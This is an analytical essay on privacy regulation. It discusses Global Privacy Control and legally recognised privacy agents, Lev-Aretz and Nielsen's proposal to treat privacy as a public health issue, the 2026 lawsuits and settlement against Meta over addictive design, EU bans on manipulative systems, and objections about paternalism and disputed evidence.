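State legislators have mostly kept relying on consent while trying to make it easier to refuse. Several states now give legal force to privacy agents, software that conveys a user's privacy choices on their behalf. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen have studied one of these, Global Privacy Control (GPC), a signal browsers send to websites to indicate that the user does not want personal data sold.

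Once a user turns on GPC in a browser such as Firefox or Brave, or installs an add-on, the browser includes the signal in every request it sends to a website. A site can also run a short script to check whether GPC is on. PPC Land's *GPC could cut EU consent banners but law must catch up first* explains that the signal has only one value, an objection to selling or sharing the user's data and to using it to target ads across different sites. If GPC is off, the browser sends no signal. The signal was deliberately kept simple because websites can identify people by unusual combinations of browser settings, and a single value adds little identifying information.

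Websites could ignore the signal if no law required them to honor it. California became the first state to make such signals binding, through rulemaking in August 2020, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Survey of Current Universal Opt-Out Mechanisms*. State authorities later took action against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, alleging that its website wasn't set up to detect GPC. Other states followed with broader wording. Colorado's law, quoted in Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues (2023), refers to "a user-selected universal opt-out mechanism" and doesn't name a particular technology. AdExchanger's *If You’re A Publisher And You Don’t Know What A UOOM Is* (2025) reports that twelve states had passed such requirements by 2025, with the last due to take effect in January 2026.

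Some experimental evidence supports moving the decision into the browser. Farronato and colleagues find that consumers gain most when they choose once for the whole browser instead of facing a banner on every site.

Lev-Aretz and Nielsen followed GPC over time for an article in progress called "Privacy Agents." According to the abstract on Baruch College's website, consumers were "not only willing but eager" to adopt the tool and were satisfied with it, although earlier privacy research had led Lev-Aretz and Nielsen to expect little interest. The abstract gives no sample size or adoption rate, so it is hard to judge how strong the finding is. It is also unclear how far the study measured behavior. The abstract refers to "strong uptake," but the program of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, PLSC (2025), describes an empirical study of consumer attitudes. The difference matters a great deal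 because the best-known puzzle in privacy research is that people's attitudes don't predict their behavior.

Wesleyan University's *Privacy Controls Important For Users, Study Says* (2023) has the same limitation. It reports that 94 percent of participants said they would use GPC, but this is a statement of intent, and Wesleyan is one of GPC's founding organizations.

If people are eager to use GPC, that poses a problem for Lev-Aretz's 2018 argument. Most of the data trading that GPC is meant to stop happens between computers, without a person looking at anyone. People who didn't mind machines handling their data would have little reason to turn it on. A simpler explanation of the privacy paradox is that protecting oneself used to take too much effort, and people accept protection when it takes one click.

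Lev-Aretz and Nielsen don't expect the good results to last. They call the present moment "transitional, not transformative," because companies have yet to push back and regulators have yet to respond fully to the new rules. When testers for Consumer Reports' *Mixed Signals* visited 40 retailers with GPC switched on, 12 still appeared to target them with ads on other websites. The result reflects poorly on GPC, even though Consumer Reports is another of its founders. Users normally can't see whether a company has obeyed the signal, so they may stay satisfied with protection they aren't getting.

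Even if every company complied fully with GPC, a lot of steering could continue. GPC is aimed at selling and sharing data and at ads that follow people between sites. It doesn't stop a company from using its own records of a customer to decide what to show her in its own app. Uber, for instance, could learn when a driver usually logs off without buying data.

Lev-Aretz and Nielsen see privacy agents as an unstable compromise, which they call a "dynamic disequilibrium." Legislators have recognized that nobody can manage hundreds of privacy policies, but they are reluctant to shift the responsibility to companies, so they let people delegate the job to software. More speculatively, the pair suggest that AI systems might already qualify as privacy agents because the state laws are worded so broadly. Such a system could adapt to the user's situation and perhaps negotiate with websites for her,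 which GPC can't do. It would also be harder to inspect, and it might serve someone other than the user. If a company that sells advertising supplied the agent, the user would have to trust that company to act against its own commercial interests.

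## Regulating digital products as public health regulates harmful ones

In June 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, used a New York Times editorial to call for warning labels on social media. He also asked Congress to stop platforms from collecting sensitive data about children and to restrict push notifications, autoplay and infinite scroll, which he wrote "prey on developing brains." "Privacy as a Matter of Public Health," by Lev-Aretz and Nielsen in volume 26 of the Columbia Science and Technology Law Review, opens with his editorial. Murthy wanted the government to change the product instead of relying on users to choose more carefully. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen want the same shift across privacy law, which they think has relied on consent for too long.

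### Cigarettes, snacks, painkillers and feeds

Lev-Aretz and Nielsen compare the technology industry with tobacco, processed food and prescription opioids. Several of the parallels they draw bear directly on manipulation.

The closest parallel is product design. Cigarette companies worked to make their products more addictive, and food companies engineered snacks full of sugar, salt and fat. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen argue that technology companies also have an incentive to exploit psychological weaknesses, because this keeps people looking at the screen and giving up data. They count social media addiction as a harm to decisional privacy, so their subject includes how companies steer people's choices as well as how they collect data. If anything, the comparison understates the problem with personalized products, because a feed can adapt to each person's weaknesses, while every cigarette in a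 pack is the same.

All four industries also benefit from information asymmetry, in which the firm knows much more than the user about the product and its risks. Purdue Pharma marketed the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than rival drugs, although it knew OxyContin was addictive. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen see similar conduct in Facebook's response after the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal documents about its products' harms. Personalization widens the gap, because the company may also know things about the user that she hasn't noticed, such as the hour when she is most likely to give in.

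The harm usually comes late, and only to some people. Not every lifelong smoker gets lung cancer, and by one estimate in the article, 3 to 19 percent of people who take prescription painkillers become addicted. Someone deciding whether to watch one more video is weighing a sure pleasure now against a small chance of harm much later. If the harm comes, she will struggle to prove in court which product caused it.

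Companies can then blame the customer. Tobacco firms called smoking a personal choice. More than twenty states passed "commonsense consumption" laws, which stop obesity lawsuits against food companies before trial. On privacy, companies can point out that the user clicked "I agree."

Lev-Aretz and Nielsen claim only that some common digital products are addictive or unjustifiably invasive, not that all are. Their argument also doesn't depend on blaming corporations, since people enjoyed alcohol and fatty meat long before modern corporations existed. Governments add fluoride to water and keep the chemical BPA out of baby bottles because individuals can't sensibly manage such things alone. A regulator can ban BPA without showing that the bottle maker meant any harm, which makes this approach helpful for personalized steering, where intent can be hard to prove.

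They make a more awkward concession when they accept that the value technology companies create may be large enough to offset the social harm, whereas they think opioids probably cost society more than the industry earned. They cite estimates that Facebook made about $200 in profit per American user, while Americans would pay less than $100 either to use social media or to have it turned off. They warn that these valuations could be wildly wrong. They conclude that plaintiffs should sue vigorously because the companies can afford to pay. But if a product's benefits may exceed its harms, there is more reason to tax it or make it safer than to treat it as an emergency.

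### From borrowed tools to an epidemic

Lev-Aretz and Nielsen place their proposals on a scale, according to how far privacy merges into public health. At the cautious end, privacy remains a separate value and its advocates borrow tools:

- Safety standards would set a minimum level of protection that people can't sign away. Maryland, for example, has banned the sale of sensitive data even when the person consents.
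- A "Personal Data FDA," modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, would audit data practices and govern them in consumers' interest.
- Awareness campaigns would teach people that sharing their own data can expose others, much as smoking harms people nearby.
- Data taxes would discourage collection and pay for help for people it harms, as some tobacco taxes pay for programs to quit smoking.
- Algorithm audits would look for discriminatory effects and reduce them.

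They particularly like taxes, which discourage harmful behavior while leaving room for choice. But a data tax would not target steering precisely, because an app can learn a lot from when someone opens it, and a company that collected little else would pay little tax.

In the middle of the scale, privacy violations count as a cause of ill health, and health authorities would help prevent them. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen cite research linking identity theft to depression, sleep problems and post-traumatic stress, and workplace monitoring to anxiety and exhaustion. They also cite a source on migrants under electronic monitoring. This is reasonable evidence that identity theft and monitoring are bad for people. It is much less relevant to hidden steering, because people who don't know that an app is timing its messages can't be anxious about the timing.

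Public health also depends on collecting data about people, which makes it an unlikely basis for protecting privacy. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen acknowledge this history, including the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, and rules that made doctors report the names of people with HIV. They answer that people give accurate information only to authorities they trust, so public health needs privacy to work. They read Murthy's editorial the same way. He wanted platforms to collect less data about children and share more with independent scientists, and these demands are consistent if the aim is to allow whatever data use serves public well-being.

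Lev-Aretz and Nielsen's most far-reaching idea is to treat privacy violations as an unchecked epidemic. Officials would monitor products continuously and tighten or relax the rules as threats changed, as they did with masks and distancing during the pandemic. The public would also stop blaming victims for having shared too much. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen call this a thought experiment and probably a "long shot," and say it would take years of study to learn whether it is feasible. Yet they end the article by urging policymakers to treat the erosion of privacy as an urgent public health crisis, which is hard to reconcile with that caution. The tools they borrow from public health look more useful, and regulators could adopt them without accepting that privacy violations are an epidemic.

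### An illustration: testing a personalized feed

Lev-Aretz and Nielsen don't work out how a "Personal Data FDA" would handle a particular product, so the following illustration is not part of their proposal.

Suppose a company wants to introduce new software for ranking its video app's feed. Under a rule modeled on drug approval, it must run a trial first. It randomly assigns adult volunteers to the new feed or a chronological one for two months, and an independent auditor measures how long they watch after midnight and how often they watch longer than they had planned. The new feed adds an average of ten minutes a night, but nearly all of the increase comes from the tenth of users who sleep worst, who watch ninety minutes more. The agency withholds approval until the company stops using signs of sleeplessness to choose videos.

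Nobody in this example has to prove that the app manipulated a particular user or that an employee intended it to. The users don't have to notice anything either.

Researchers can already run this kind of trial. Platformer's *The infinite scroll goes on trial* describes a Nature study that randomly assigned X users to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Users of the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important. Turning the algorithm off didn't reverse the effects, and the researchers expected them to last because users had started following more conservative activists. Earlier research on Facebook and Instagram found little effect from ranking, so a regulator would need to test each product separately.

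The rule would still be harder to run than food regulation. A cereal recipe can stay the same for years, but a company may adjust its ranking software every week, so any approval would soon be out of date. The auditor would also need to know who sleeps badly, sensitive information that a privacy regulator would normally want fewer people to have.

### The lawsuits against Meta

Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine against unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water. It lets a government seek money to repair a widespread harm without tracing one person's addiction to one company's conduct. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen identify the two most successful ways around the problem of proving causation as public nuisance claims and claims that the company misled people or failed to warn them. In 2023, Seattle's school district made a nuisance claim against social media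 companies including Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. School districts that bring such claims argue that widespread social media addiction makes children harder to educate.

Even so, Lev-Aretz and Nielsen think litigation has rarely, if ever, changed the product itself. Smokers lost in court for decades before internal documents showed what the tobacco companies had known. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay the states more than $200 billion and restrict their marketing, but cigarettes still caused cancer. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen added that, when their article came out, claims about addictive social media had yet to produce a substantial victory.

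That changed in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks, as Scientific American reports. The jury awarded $6 million to the plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman who said she was hooked on YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Meta appealed in July, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

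New Mexico won the clearest victory for the nuisance theory. In March, a jury there found thousands of violations, with penalties of $375 million. In August, a judge ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, as Moon (2026) reports in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico*. He also ordered warnings on the platforms and a 90-hour monthly limit for users under 18, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). But he didn't order Meta to change its algorithms. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) attributes this to concerns about free speech and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post.

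Meta said it would appeal, and the opioid cases suggest it has some chance of winning. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $572 million for deceptively marketing opioids, in a case that Lev-Aretz and Nielsen call a landmark. The state's supreme court reversed the decision two years later.

The largest case ended in a settlement on August 26, 2026, during the second week of a trial in Oakland. Meta admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to about $17 billion. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen had described this as a nuisance case, but the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) emphasizes children's privacy, false advertising and unfair competition. For users under 18, the main changes are:

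- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- a default block on the apps from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery
- an option to switch to a feed that isn't personalized

Meta must also give an independent auditor access to its staff, systems and raw data. This is close to the audits that Lev-Aretz and Nielsen want. But as Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, the auditor's recommendations are non-binding, except that Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious problem the auditor finds. The states apparently must also keep the reports confidential, so parents would still know much less than Meta about the product.

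The court has since entered the settlement as a judgment, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. The settlement delivers only part of what Murthy asked for. It limits notifications, but autoplay continues unless a teenager or parent turns it off, according to EPIC, and the settlement doesn't address infinite scroll. The personalized feed also remains the default unless a parent changes it.

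Lev-Aretz and Nielsen's claim about litigation is now somewhat too strong, but it still has merit. Lawsuits have changed when and for how long teenagers can use Instagram, but have made few changes to the software that learns what holds their attention. The new limits also don't apply to adults.

The settlement also shows the drawback of regulating one company at a time. About $5 billion of it depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta (2026) argues that the protections will be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them too. Meta benefits if its rivals face the same limits, but its argument has merit, because a teenager who reaches Instagram's time limit can open TikTok. A safety standard would cover all of these companies at once.

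The litigation continued in late 2026. More than 1,000 suits by school districts were still pending after the settlement, though one Kentucky district had settled with Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google for $27 million, according to Stocktonia. An October trial against Meta and Snap was only the second in a suit by individual plaintiffs, according to Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026). Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with the teenage plaintiff during the trial.

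### Direct bans in Europe

The European Union has banned some kinds of manipulation outright. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies when a system impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to decide differently, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both took effect in February 2025. An Uber message timed to a driver's unpaid bills might violate the second ban if the harm were serious enough.

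These bans cover systems whose objective or effect is to distort behavior. Covering effects helps with software that learns by trial and error to target people on their worst evenings, although a company's lawyers could still argue about the word "purposefully."

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban doesn't require significant harm, but it excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers. This exception could be large for steering that depends on personal data. The act also requires the largest platforms to offer everyone, including adults, a version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling.

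A ban on manipulation comes closer to addressing the wrong that Susser and his co-authors describe, because it targets interference with a decision. But to enforce it, a regulator has to show that the interference happened. The safety test for the video app avoids this difficulty by measuring results, though it misses manipulation that does no measurable damage.

### Paternalism

There is something odd about limiting people's choices to protect their ability to choose. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen discuss a version of this objection from the economist Edward Glaeser, who argued that evidence of human irrationality may be a reason for governments to make fewer decisions for people. They reply that the harms in their case studies are too extreme for his models. They add that he was especially worried about soft paternalism, such as campaigns to stigmatize a habit, whereas many of their reforms are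 hard paternalism, rules that restrict what people can do. They leave a full answer for future work.

This reply is weak because most people who dislike being nudged by the government won't be reassured to hear that it plans to use bans instead. Still, a ban is public and voters can demand its repeal, while an official nudge may go unnoticed.

The objection can also be politically powerful. In the 1970s, consumer advocates asked the Federal Trade Commission to ban advertising of unhealthy food to children. The Washington Post accused the agency of acting as a national nanny, and Congress let its funding lapse, briefly shutting it down. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen see less resistance to protecting children online. But Platformer reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, raised the same objection at the Los Angeles trial, calling restrictions on beauty filters "paternalistic" and "overbearing."

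A stronger reply to the paternalism objection is that some rules restrict users, while others restrict only companies. A two-hour limit stops someone from doing something she may want to do, which is much easier to justify for a child than for an adult. A rule against timing messages to a person's low moods restricts only the company, because the user never chose the timing and can still open the app whenever she likes. The objection has little force against such rules, which also address manipulation most directly.

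A legal objection may matter more in the United States. Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some observers think the states won concessions from Meta that courts would have found unconstitutional if a law had imposed them. The comparison with tobacco is of limited help here because a feed, unlike a cigarette, consists largely of speech.

### Disputed evidence

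The evidence that social media harms people is less settled than the evidence that smoking does. Scientific American describes research that finds an addictive effect roughly like that of gambling, but also evidence that young people who use social media in moderation have higher well-being than those who don't use it. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen cite an analysis covering 32 countries in which estimates of social media addiction range from 5 to 25 percent. The wide range suggests researchers don't yet agree on what they are measuring.

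Lev-Aretz and Nielsen answer that public health officials often act before they have a full chain of causal evidence. They quote Murthy, who wrote that in an emergency "you don't have the luxury to wait for perfect information." This is a good argument for measures that burden people little and are easy to undo, such as muting notifications during school hours. It is weaker for taxes or approval requirements, which could deprive people of products they value. The argument also assumes there is an emergency, which is part of what critics dispute.

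The health framing creates some of this difficulty. If manipulation is wrong because it interferes with a person's decisions, a regulator can object to hidden timing without showing that it makes anyone ill. If the case rests on health, companies can demand medical evidence and cite every study that finds no harm. Tobacco companies exploited scientific doubt for decades. Lev-Aretz and Nielsen know that history well, but they don't discuss the risk that their framing would invite the same tactic.
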